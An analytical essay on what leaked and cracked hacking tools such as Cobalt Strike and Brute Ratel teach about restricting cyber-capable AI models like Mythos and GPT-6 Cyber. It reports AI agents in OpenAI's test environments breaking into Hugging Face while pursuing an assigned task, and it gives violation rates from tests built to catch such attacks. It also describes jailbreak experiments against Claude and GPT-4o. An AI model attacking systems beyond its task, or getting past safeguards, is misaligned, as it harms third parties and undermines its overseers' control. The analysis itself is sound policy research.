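# What leaked and cracked hacking tools teach about restricting dual-use AI models

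## What offensive security tools are and how they escape control

Offensive security tools are programs that attack computer systems, made for authorised testing or state operations. Companies sell some of them, volunteers publish others, and intelligence agencies build their own in secret. For two decades, copies have repeatedly reached people the makers never meant to have them. Since April 2026, the developers of the strongest AI models have faced a similar problem. Their models can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them, and Anthropic and OpenAI give full access to those abilities only to customers they have approved.

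### Why defenders need attackers' tools

Much of the lawful demand comes from red teams, which organisations pay to attack them as a test of their defences. NIST's *red team*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, describes a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Such a team might trick an employee into opening a file, take over that employee's laptop and work from there towards the payroll system, then tell the client how far it got and whether anyone noticed. If the client's security software stops the team only because it recognises the team's program, the client learns little about how it would fare against a criminal with a better one, so makers compete on stealth. The developers of Brute Ratel C4, a commercial product for red teams, designed it to avoid detection by antivirus and similar software, according to MITRE's *Brute Ratel C4*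 (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods.

A red team differs from a criminal hacker in having permission, which can't be determined from a tool's code. Under the rules of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, dual-use work counts as abuse when the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or exceeds it. These criteria all concern the user and the target rather than the tool. Removing a tool's dangerous features would remove what red teams pay for, so its maker has to keep it from criminals by controlling who has it.

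How much an escape matters depends on how long the tool stays useful. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a specific software flaw. It is most useful before a patch exists, when both the flaw and the exploit can be called a zero-day. Once the software's maker releases a patch, the exploit stops working on machines where the patch is installed. It usually remains useful elsewhere, because some owners patch late or never, and attackers can rework old code to get around updates. CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, a case record from a NATO-affiliated research centre, describes how users altered EXTRABACON, a leaked exploit for Cisco equipment, to work on newer versions of Cisco's software.

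A command-and-control framework is software for controlling computers that have already been compromised. Brute Ratel, for example, places small agents on these machines, which the operator uses to run commands, copy files, take screenshots and move to neighbouring machines. Much of this relies on operating system functions meant for ordinary administration, so no vendor can stop it with a patch. Defenders can write detection signatures, which are patterns that security software uses to recognise a tool in files, memory or network traffic, but the tool's users can then alter it to avoid them. A framework that escaped its maker's control years ago may still be useful to a criminal if somebody keeps updating it to avoid detection, so time limits the damage from a lost framework much less than from a lost exploit.

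### Four routes out

Some makers publish their tools openly. Anyone has been able to download Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits, since 2003. Criminals also crack licences by removing the check that ties a program to a paying customer, as they have done repeatedly with Cobalt Strike, the best-known commercial command-and-control framework. Customers can leak their copies too. In 2025 a buyer of Shellter Elite, a program that disguises code from antivirus software, leaked its copy, and criminals used it to spread data-stealing malware. Finally, someone can take a tool from its maker, as seems to have happened to the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group called the Shadow Brokers began to release and auction the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016.

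The route by which a tool escapes matters because it shows who could have prevented the escape. The maker decides whether to publish a tool. A crack bypasses the licence, a customer leak depends on whom the maker chose to sell to, and theft depends on the maker's security. Real cases combine these routes, since a cracked copy starts as somebody's genuine copy. MITRE records that a cracked copy of Brute Ratel leaked into the criminal underground in September 2022, less than two years after the product appeared. Whatever the route, a complete working program ends up on a machine the maker cannot access.

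### Restricted AI models

A restricted AI model is one whose strongest dual-use abilities are available only to approved users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to have them first.

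Anthropic has since offered the same underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

OpenAI trains separate models for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, was its fourth that year. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company trains these models to improve their security skills and make them refuse less. Users get access through a programme called Daybreak, which has a Red tier for offensive work such as simulated attacks and a Blue tier for defensive work such as code review. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a select group within the Red tier. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios,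 2026) reports that the company had already begun in April to rely less on limiting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them.

In both designs, the public model is close in capability to the restricted one. A user who gets past Fable's safeguards has Mythos's capabilities for that task. A user who gets past the refusals of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, has something nearly as strong as GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long multistep tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Vetting, which means checking who customers are and what they will do before giving them access, is therefore only as effective as the filters on the public model.

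### A copy and a hosted service

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer. Customers of Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber get hosted access rather than the weights. They send requests over a network to machines that the developer or its cloud provider runs, and receive answers. Riley writes that requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the programming interface must by default come from approved networks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company by default requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. A developer that hosts its model can watch what customers do, close an account the same day and tighten a filter for everybody at once, while the maker of Cobalt Strike can do none of this to a cracked copy.

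*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) connects this arrangement with structured access, the idea that developers should keep the model itself and offer dangerous abilities through an interface they can monitor, log and restrict. The paper adds that providers' own abuse reports show users getting past the protections. Even so, a developer loses less when a user bypasses a hosted model's protections than when someone cracks a software licence, because the user doesn't get a copy of the model and the developer can fix the flaw.

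A developer whose model weights leak is in the same position as the makers of leaked hacking tools. Happe and colleagues note that people can strip the guardrails from models whose weights are public. The main remaining limit is hardware, because the largest models need more computing power than most people can obtain. A state or a well-funded gang could therefore probably use stolen weights before a lone criminal could.

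| Route | Offensive security tool | Restricted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Anyone can download and keep it | The developer releases the weights, with the same result |
| Cracked licence | A copy runs without its check, for good | A user gets past the safeguards, until the developer repairs them |
| Customer leak | A genuine copy passes to outsiders | An approved user shares or loses an account, until the developer closes it |
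| Theft from the maker | The thief holds the tool | The thief holds the weights, and the developer loses all control over that copy |

OpenAI bars approved organisations from extending Trusted Access to third parties or building it into products for outside users, to try to stop access from spreading through customers. Lessons from the history of offensive security tools about vetting and theft already apply to hosted models. The lessons about tracking down escaped copies would apply only once a model's weights were outside the developer's control.

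Anthropic has also added a narrower kind of access. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model directly, and much lower when they receive only a particular output, such as a patch or an alert. Its Claude Security service runs Mythos over a customer's own code and returns the flaws it finds, with severity ratings and suggested fixes, without giving the customer access to the model. This is roughly how a red team's client receives a report but not the tools used to produce it.

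### How a model differs from a tool

A conventional tool offers a fixed list of actions. Happe and colleagues observe that Metasploit opened exploits to many more people, but its curated modules limited what they could do, and the operator chose the target. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by running other programs, has no such list. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train its attack skills. They came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. Because there was no separate attack module to leave out, as a vendor could with a conventional tool, Anthropic had to build filters around the whole model.

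Generality also means that an approved user can do harm by accident. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. To test GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI surrounded a difficult assignment with easily hacked services and counted any attack on them as a violation. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, the model committed violations in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor, and that OpenAI observed none with the instructions. Licensing does not help prevent this kind of failure, because the customer is genuine and means well.

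A model can write attacks that did not exist before, and this matters more to anyone planning to contain a leak. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way of running code on a remote machine overnight, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run code of its choice, and no other model did so with any of them in the same standard set-up. Shao reports that by November, researchers using GPT-6 Cyber had developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software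 of many servers, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. However, neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenge set.

A model therefore stays useful over time, as a framework does, and can keep producing new exploits. Once a vendor patches the flaw behind a stolen exploit, the exploit no longer works on patched machines, but someone who holds a model can use it to look for another flaw. Happe and colleagues see the same difficulty in disclosure. Someone who has written a single exploit can warn the affected vendor and withhold the code until a patch is out, but the builder of a general agent has no specific vendor to warn.

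A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hosted access guards against many other risks but doesn't prevent this, because any customer can collect outputs by using the service. Anthropic tries to block the practice. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the filters on Fable 5 cover attempts to extract or replicate the model's capabilities, as well as requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

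Few controls can stop misuse outright, because there are so many ways around them. It is more useful to ask whether a control slowed misuse, for whom, and for how long. Attackers who lose one tool may move to another (displacement), so a control can slow beginners without affecting experts. It can also slow defenders, since the restrictions on general-purpose models block legitimate security work too. Restricting a model delays misuse only until an unrestricted model can do the same things. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. A delay of that length helps a good deal only if software makers use it to patch their products.

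## Deciding whether restriction is worth its cost

Whether restricting a tool is worth the burden on defenders depends on how much damage attackers would do with the tool and what they would use instead. Metasploit is a useful baseline because its makers have never restricted it.

### Metasploit and the argument for open release

The security researcher HD Moore started Metasploit, a collection of exploits, in 2003. A user picks an exploit, a target and the code to run there if the attack works. Once someone has added a difficult exploit, anyone can use it, including people who could not have written it. Rapid7, an American security company, bought the project in 2009 and kept the core free while selling paid editions. Both security testers and criminals adopted it as a standard tool.

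Happe and colleagues place such tools in a dispute that goes back to the 1990s. Many practitioners wanted full disclosure, the open publication of flaws and tools to force vendors and system owners to act. Vendors and the response teams that coordinate fixes wanted whoever found a flaw to tell them privately, agree on when to release the patch, and publish afterwards.

Some arguments for openness rest on predictions that researchers can check. Public exploit code shows a doubtful vendor that a flaw is real, which should speed up the repair. It might also let administrators protect themselves before a patch exists and let security companies write detection signatures sooner. Another argument is that openness is fairer, because a small company that can't pay for a red team can run Metasploit itself, while a rich gang will get exploits either way.

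Many attackers are neither rich nor skilled, and a free collection gives them what they lack, which weakens the fairness argument. Happe and colleagues apply the medical principle of doing no harm, arguing that a maker ought to withhold a tool if it helps malicious users much more than it helps defenders. To apply this rule, a maker needs some measure of how much the tool helps each group, which several studies of exploit code have tried to provide.

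### Whether public exploit code leads to more attacks

Most flaws never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. About 4.1 per cent of flaws had code within a year. When code did appear, it took a median of two days, though a slow minority raised the mean to 91 days. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the release dates of 11,079 public exploits with those of the patches and found that 14 per cent came out before the patch and half within a month after it.

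Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) examined whether attackers use the exploit code that others publish. Kenna sold software that helped organisations decide what to patch first, and it paid the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to do the analysis. The data covered 13 million machines and other assets at nearly 500 organisations, along with attacks detected by Fortinet's security devices. Of almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, 6.5 per cent had public exploit code and 3.7 per cent came under attack. Only 1.3 per cent fell into both groups.

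Those shares mean that attackers exploited a fifth of the flaws with public code and under 3 per cent of the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws they exploited had no public code that Kenna knew of, so many attackers managed without it. But among exploited flaws, those with public code drew almost 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations.

Timing seemed to matter too. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began on average 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. The gap was 47 days in an earlier volume of the series, which had less data. Kenna warns against relying heavily on either number, because the gap grows with the length of the period studied.

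Some of these differences would exist even if publishing code had no effect, because people write exploits for the flaws most worth attacking. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a popular web server, unlike one in an obscure printer driver, attracts both researchers who want to demonstrate it and criminals who want to use it. Householder and colleagues found signs of this selection. Certain types of flaw were much more likely than others to get public code, and a higher severity score raised the chance slightly.

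When Kenna Security compared only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the gap widened from fifteenfold to nearly thirtyfold. This makes it less likely that the gap exists only because the comparison group is full of minor flaws. But remote flaws still differ in how many machines have them and how reliably an attack works, so the fifteenfold figure probably overstates the effect of publication.

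The 98-day figure has a similar weakness. Sometimes code is public before the patch because somebody captured an exploit that criminals were already using, so the attacks led to the publication. Kenna says it "ruled out all other hypotheses" for the shift, but it tested only whether early code speeds up repairs and whether it speeds up detection. A better test would compare attacks on each flaw just before and just after someone published code for it.

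Kenna's data are more useful on the supposed benefits of early publication. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit came before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Part of the difference may be the wait for a patch, since Kenna counted from the day the flaw became public. Still, if public exploit code made organisations hurry, the effect was too small to close the gap. Detection signatures also appeared more slowly when the exploit came first, perhaps because a surprise release disrupts coordination between the people who find flaws, vendors and security companies.

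The evidence is therefore strongest against publishing exploit code before a patch is released, which probably helps attackers and has no visible benefit in these data. The evidence against publishing it afterwards is weaker. In Kenna's earlier volume, defenders were ahead of attackers for most of the first year when the patch came before the code, but lost most of that advantage when the code came first.

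The developer of a model that finds new flaws can't wait for a patch in this way, so opening such a model to everyone is closer to publishing exploit code for many flaws before they are patched. But Kenna's data end in 2020, when an attacker without public code needed a skilled person to write an exploit. If a model can write one overnight, as Mythos Preview did for Anthropic's engineers, keeping exploit code private protects less than it used to.

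### Free substitutes for Cobalt Strike

A framework such as Cobalt Strike is easier to replace than a zero-day, because a capable programmer can write another without having to discover a secret flaw. Several people have done so and published the source code. One such framework is Sliver, from the testing company Bishop Fox, which criminals can use without removing a licence check or deceiving a vendor.

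AdaptixC2 is a more recent example. Its main developer, who goes by RalfHacker, expressed interest in August 2024 in building a public framework similar to Empire, an older free one, according to Cyberwarzone's *AdaptixC2 Framework*. In early May 2025, Unit 42 saw attackers using AdaptixC2 on several victims' systems. Some of them had posed as IT support staff on Microsoft Teams and talked employees into a remote-assistance session. Unit 42 also describes an attack on a financial institution in Asia in which the intruders used AdaptixC2 alongside Fog ransomware.

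Silent Push, another security company, found criminals using the AdaptixC2 framework in August 2025. It cites a report that an affiliate of Akira, a ransomware operation with more than 250 victims, had also used it. The Record's *Open-source AdaptixC2 hacking tool has fans in Russian cybercrime underground* describes one campaign in which attackers posed as Ukraine's national police and sent malicious PDF files. Real intrusions came about nine months after the stated wish.

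AdaptixC2 offers much of what buyers want from Cobalt Strike, including ways to hide its traffic. It also runs Beacon Object Files, small add-on programs in a format that Cobalt Strike introduced, so users can reuse many of the add-ons written for Cobalt Strike. *AdaptixC2 Uncovered*, a blog post by the security company Hunt.io, counts 102 active servers, though the count can't show which are run by criminals and which by testers.

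Silent Push found that RalfHacker promotes the framework on a Russian-language Telegram channel and calls himself a malware developer, but it says there is too little evidence to judge how far he is involved in the crimes. His involvement makes little difference to the argument about restriction, because anyone can take the tool from GitHub, whatever its developer intended.

It is unclear how much of this came from attackers leaving Cobalt Strike, whose cracked copies police had begun to take down. Unit 42 puts more weight on the fact that few defenders knew AdaptixC2 and that attackers could rework its code to avoid detection. Either way, a criminal who can't get Cobalt Strike today has a free alternative that is good enough for ransomware. The vendor of an ordinary framework may still want to restrict it, if only because criminal use leads antivirus companies to detect the product, which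 makes it less useful to paying customers, but the vendor shouldn't expect this to delay attackers for long.

### How quickly other models catch up

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview's lead to last longer than it did. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it estimated that another company would need six to eighteen months to release one with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos.

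AISI also runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 later finished it in two of ten. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. The estimate of at least six months had lasted a little over three weeks.

Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, stressed that GPT-5.5 was generally available, but Axios pointed out that it had strict guardrails for anyone OpenAI hadn't vetted. Attackers who could get past those guardrails therefore gained a model as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, while other attackers gained much less.

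Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter more for the rest, since their safeguards are easy to remove. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the strongest open model at the time and did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, almost seven months older.

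AISI trusted the result from the short tasks more, since it had far fewer simulated networks than tasks. It also thought its set-up slightly understated what the open models could do, as it had made no special effort to improve their performance. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. A long run on the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

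Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets similar figures from its own indices. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on general ability since January 2026.

In July AISI cautioned that its figures did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Open models have since repeated it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matches Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published the model's weights in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

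Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, lets a follower catch up without discovering the same skills from scratch. Tight restriction makes distillation harder, because a model open to about 40 organisations gives outsiders far fewer chances to collect answers than a filtered public version does. Mythos Preview's attack skills came with its general ones, so a rival that distils only harmless programming work from a public model such as Fable may still pick up some of the attack ability that the filters block.

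Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls "fall apart" once models become widely available, because people can leak, replicate or independently rebuild even a gated model. They want defenders to build their own attacking agents, confine them to audited test networks and pass on what they learn to purely defensive agents. They don't propose open release as the remedy. It is hard to say how much distillation has helped models catch up, since the tests measure what a model can do and not how it learned to do it.

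### The software around the model

All these comparisons attribute hacking skill to the model alone, but in practice a model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tasks and tools, tracks what it has tried and checks its results. Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive capability comes from the model and the harness together, and that restricting models is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

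The main experiment used a program of about 550 lines, written for the test with nine flaws, each of a different type, and some harmless code that looked suspicious. Several copies of a very small open model (1.2 billion parameters) were used to look for the flaws. The full harness searched the code for known danger patterns, gave each copy its own role, and ran the program on hand-made test inputs under a tool that reports memory errors. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a consumer laptop.

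The researchers then switched off the hand-made parts, so the same model had to find the flaws itself. It could not crash the program through any of the nine, though it pointed to two of the vulnerable lines and correctly named the type of flaw for one.

This is good evidence that a model can get credit in a headline score for work that other software did. Seven of the nine finds came from the pattern search and the hand-made inputs, and the only one credited to the model duplicated another component's find. It is much weaker evidence about whether to restrict Mythos. The researchers had improved the harness over five versions against the same nine flaws, and they say that the perfect score means little on its own. They also never varied the size of the model. The result could even be read as supporting restriction, since a weak model alone achieved almost nothing and ordinary security software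 did most of the remaining work.

AgentFlow, another project that Riegler and colleagues discuss, is a stronger case. With the model held fixed, success on a set of 89 tasks ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent depending on the harness. AgentFlow also searched automatically for a better harness around an open-weight model and used it to look for flaws in a widely used web browser. It found ten zero-days, two of them critical, and the vendor confirmed all ten. The search took 192 graphics processors seven days, so probably only well-funded attackers could repeat it.

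An early hint of this came in the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reports that the security firm AISLE gave freely downloadable models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found bugs, and the models detected several of the bugs. But AISLE already knew where to look, and Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the difficult part is finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and then proving that it can be exploited. An attacker could build a pipeline that cuts a large program into pieces and feeds them to a small model one by one, but building it takes skill that a Mythos user wouldn't need.

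Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also assesses the risk of the full system, and warns that testing models in isolation materially understates the danger. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that sells cyber services, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm, but on this point it agrees with academics who sell no such services.

Riegler and colleagues answer several objections to their argument. One is that restrictions still delay attacks. They agree but say the delay applies to particular attacks on particular products, while the general class of capability has already spread, as GPT-5.5 showed. Another objection is that building a good harness takes expertise, so restricting the best models still stops the typical attacker. They reply that policy is aimed at states, organised criminals and other persistent groups, who have that expertise, and that a harness becomes widely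 available once someone publishes it.

The second reply concedes too much. In Kenna Security's data, attacks were concentrated on flaws with publicly available exploit code. Even if selection effects explain much of this pattern, it suggests that attackers who depend on other people's work account for a large share of attacks. A restriction that stopped only these attackers would still prevent a lot of harm, as long as nobody published a comparable model and harness together.

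### Expressing the benefit in months

A developer can put these considerations into one figure for each kind of attacker. It takes the date on which it could have released the model to everyone, and the earliest date on which that attacker could get something equally useful elsewhere. The difference is the lead that restriction buys:

lead = date of the attacker's earliest equal substitute − date of possible open release

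The substitute may be a rival's model, an open-weight model, a distilled copy, stolen weights or an older model in a better harness, and only the first to become available counts. The figures for Mythos Preview, counting from 7 April 2026, are roughly as follows.

| Attacker | Earliest known substitute | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Can get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, with AISI's results on 30 April | About three weeks |
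| Needs a model without safeguards | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with open weights in November | About seven months at most |
| Has experts and many processors | An open-weight model in a harness like AgentFlow's | Under seven months, by an unknown amount |

Seven months is an upper limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, so a weaker open model may have matched the preview sooner. November was the earliest date in the range that Cheng and colleagues forecast in May.

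A lead in months can be converted into a difference in ability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months in February 2026. At that rate, a model with a lead of *m* months can complete tasks 2^(*m*/4.7) times as long. The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured in July corresponds to tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the best open model can finish work that takes a person ten hours, the best closed one can finish work that takes 18 to 28 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the trend, so the real difference was probably larger in the spring.

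Judging the lead also requires an accurate count of safeguard failures. In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues sent 225 attempted jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, to each of two older models. An AI judge scored Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40 per cent of the attempts, but a person who read those answers found nothing in them that would help anyone do harm. A developer relying on the judge's score would have wrongly concluded that it had lost its lead. For GPT-4o, the same reader found usable harmful content in 45.8 per cent of the attempts. Only one person read the answers, but three automated graders also rated GPT-4o much worse than Claude.

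Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Riegler and colleagues describe, includes the same comparison with substitutes. It runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time without extra expertise. A jailbreak's score should therefore fall as public models improve, just as the lead does.

The value of a month's lead depends on how much harm attackers would do with the model in that month, and on whether defenders use the time to patch. Nobody has a good estimate of the harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of critical flaw disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Those disclosures came before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an open model at the level of Mythos 5 can't have caused them. They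 also don't show that criminals used the flaws. Lambert took the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system was working.

The costs also add up each month, and they are easier to see. Every defender outside Anthropic's small group of partners had to wait for Mythos Preview along with the attackers. Nolan reports that some security experts and open-source developers thought the world would be safer if all defenders could use it to find and patch flaws. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab objected that so much depended on a few private companies that aren't accountable to the public.

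Filters on public models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in. Happe and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, the company wanted to investigate with Anthropic's Opus, but the model's cyber safeguards blocked the request. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

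Papadatos's point favours restriction while the model is ahead of what attackers can get, since slow defenders such as hospitals gain most from extra time. Once attackers have an equal substitute, keeping the model from hospitals no longer protects them. A developer that restricts a model should therefore reassess its lead whenever a strong rival or open-weight model appears, and widen access for defenders as the lead shrinks.

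## Vetting customers and enforcing the licence

Sellers of command-and-control frameworks vet their customers and build a licence check into the program to keep everyone else from running it. Cobalt Strike has had both protections for years, but cracked copies have still circulated.

### How Fortra sells Cobalt Strike

Fortra, the American software company that owns Cobalt Strike, screens every order and trial request. Its staff look for signs of deception, check foreign applicants against US government lists of barred parties, and consider where each applicant is and whether it has a plausible use for the tool. Only approved applicants can download the tool. They must agree to use it ethically, and some must also accept a statement of permitted uses. Fortra deliberately makes the trial version worse at evading security software.

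Strategic Cyber, which created Cobalt Strike and was later acquired by Fortra, described a request that tested this process. A detective in a small-town police department asked for a trial from a government email address. The department's identity and location raised no concern, but the staff couldn't see why such a small force would need Cobalt Strike, so they refused. A few days later they received an oddly written reply from the same address, under the name "Minolta Copier". The address matched a model of office printer. The staff concluded that someone had hacked the department, so they phoned to warn it.

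Checking identity alone would have let this request through, because the police department was real. Asking why the department needed the tool stopped the sale, but an intruder in a security consultancy's email system would have had a good answer. Strategic Cyber acknowledges that screening reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The company keeps secret the warning signs it looks for, which makes sense, but outsiders can't tell how many bad customers it misses.

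A new one-year licence for Cobalt Strike costs at least $3,540 per user. The program needs an authorisation file to start, which is an encrypted record of the licence and its expiry date. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* explains that customers normally get this file from the company's update server. Since version 4.9, each file works with only one release, which limits what an outsider can do with a file they obtain. A running server checks its file every morning and shuts down 14 days after the licence expires.

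Cobalt Strike contacts Fortra only to fetch updates, and customers can use it on a network with no internet connection. This suits testers who work on isolated systems, but Fortra can't reach a copy whose owner never requests an update. If Fortra learned that a customer was a criminal, it could refuse them the next release, but the installed copy could run until its licence expired.

### How old versions stay in circulation

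Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, writes that criminals and state hackers downloaded trials of Cobalt Strike and either cracked them or found a way to get the full version. In *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*, Thomas writes that someone posted source code for version 4.0 on GitHub in November 2020. He says the leak made the tool easier to get for free, and that ransomware groups and state hackers then adopted it widely. Microsoft reports that criminals steal and crack older versions, despite Fortra's strict vetting.

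Dark Reading's *Google Releases YARA Rules to Disrupt Cobalt Strike Abuse* attributes attackers' use of cracked copies to vetting, which stopped them from buying Cobalt Strike. Vetting would have partly succeeded if cracked copies were much worse than genuine ones. But the cracked trial versions that Recorded Future describes suggest that some attackers would have avoided paying even without vetting.

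Cracked copies are only slightly worse than licensed ones. Bitdefender's *34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike hacking tool found in the wild* quotes Greg Sinclair, a security engineer at Google, who says they are as powerful as the retail product but hard to upgrade. Security Affairs reports that Google's researchers found the cracked versions used in real attacks were typically at least one release behind. That lag matters little for a framework, which stays useful as long as somebody keeps altering it to avoid detection.

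The licence check is easy to remove because it is part of a program on a machine that someone else controls, and that person can change any software on the machine. A more elaborate check takes longer to remove, but only one skilled person has to do the work, and everyone else can copy the result. In *Nighthawk*, MDSec, the British company that sells a rival framework of that name, concedes that any licensing system can be cracked.

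After a sale, a vendor has lasting control only over what it hasn't yet supplied, such as updates, which come from its own server. A criminal can alter a copy of Cobalt Strike to run without a licence, but to get the next release they still need a genuine customer's credentials or another leaked copy.

### The Brute Ratel case

Brute Ratel began as a part-time project by Chetan Nayak, a security engineer in India who had worked for the American companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike. He put it on sale in December 2020 and quit his job to work on it full-time in January 2022. That May he announced that he had more than 350 customers and 480 licences, according to Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal*. A one-year licence cost $2,500 per user and $2,250 to renew.

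The vetting was light. Ankura (2022), a consultancy, describes a manual check that required buyers to supply an email address at a valid business domain. Anyone who registers a company and a website can meet that requirement.

On 19 May 2022, someone uploaded a file containing Brute Ratel to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with security products and lets researchers examine them. None of the 56 products flagged it. Unit 42 linked the file to an attack and noticed that its packaging resembled the work of APT29, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. Nayak replied that the attackers had used a licence leaked by an aggrieved employee, according to SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*. According to Ankura, he also said he had revoked the licence.

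Other criminals reportedly bought licences directly. Vitali Kremez, head of the intelligence firm AdvIntel, said that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had created fake US companies to pass the verification. Several articles repeat the claim, including Tech Newsday's *Ransomware, Hacking Groups Transition To Brute Ratel From Cobalt Strike* (2022), but all appear to rely on Kremez, so they don't corroborate one another.

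His account is plausible, because other criminals have built more elaborate fronts. KrebsOnSecurity's *The Stark Truth Behind the Resurgence of Russia’s Fin7* (2024) reports that FIN7, a Russian-linked crime group, used fake security companies called Combi Security and Bastion Secure to hire security experts, whose work then aided ransomware attacks. A front that can fool professional job applicants could probably pass a check of its email domain, and $2,500 is a small expense for a ransomware gang.

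Nayak could revoke a customer's licence if he learned of abuse and worked out whose licence was involved. Revoking it would stop the attackers only if their copy still contained a working licence check.

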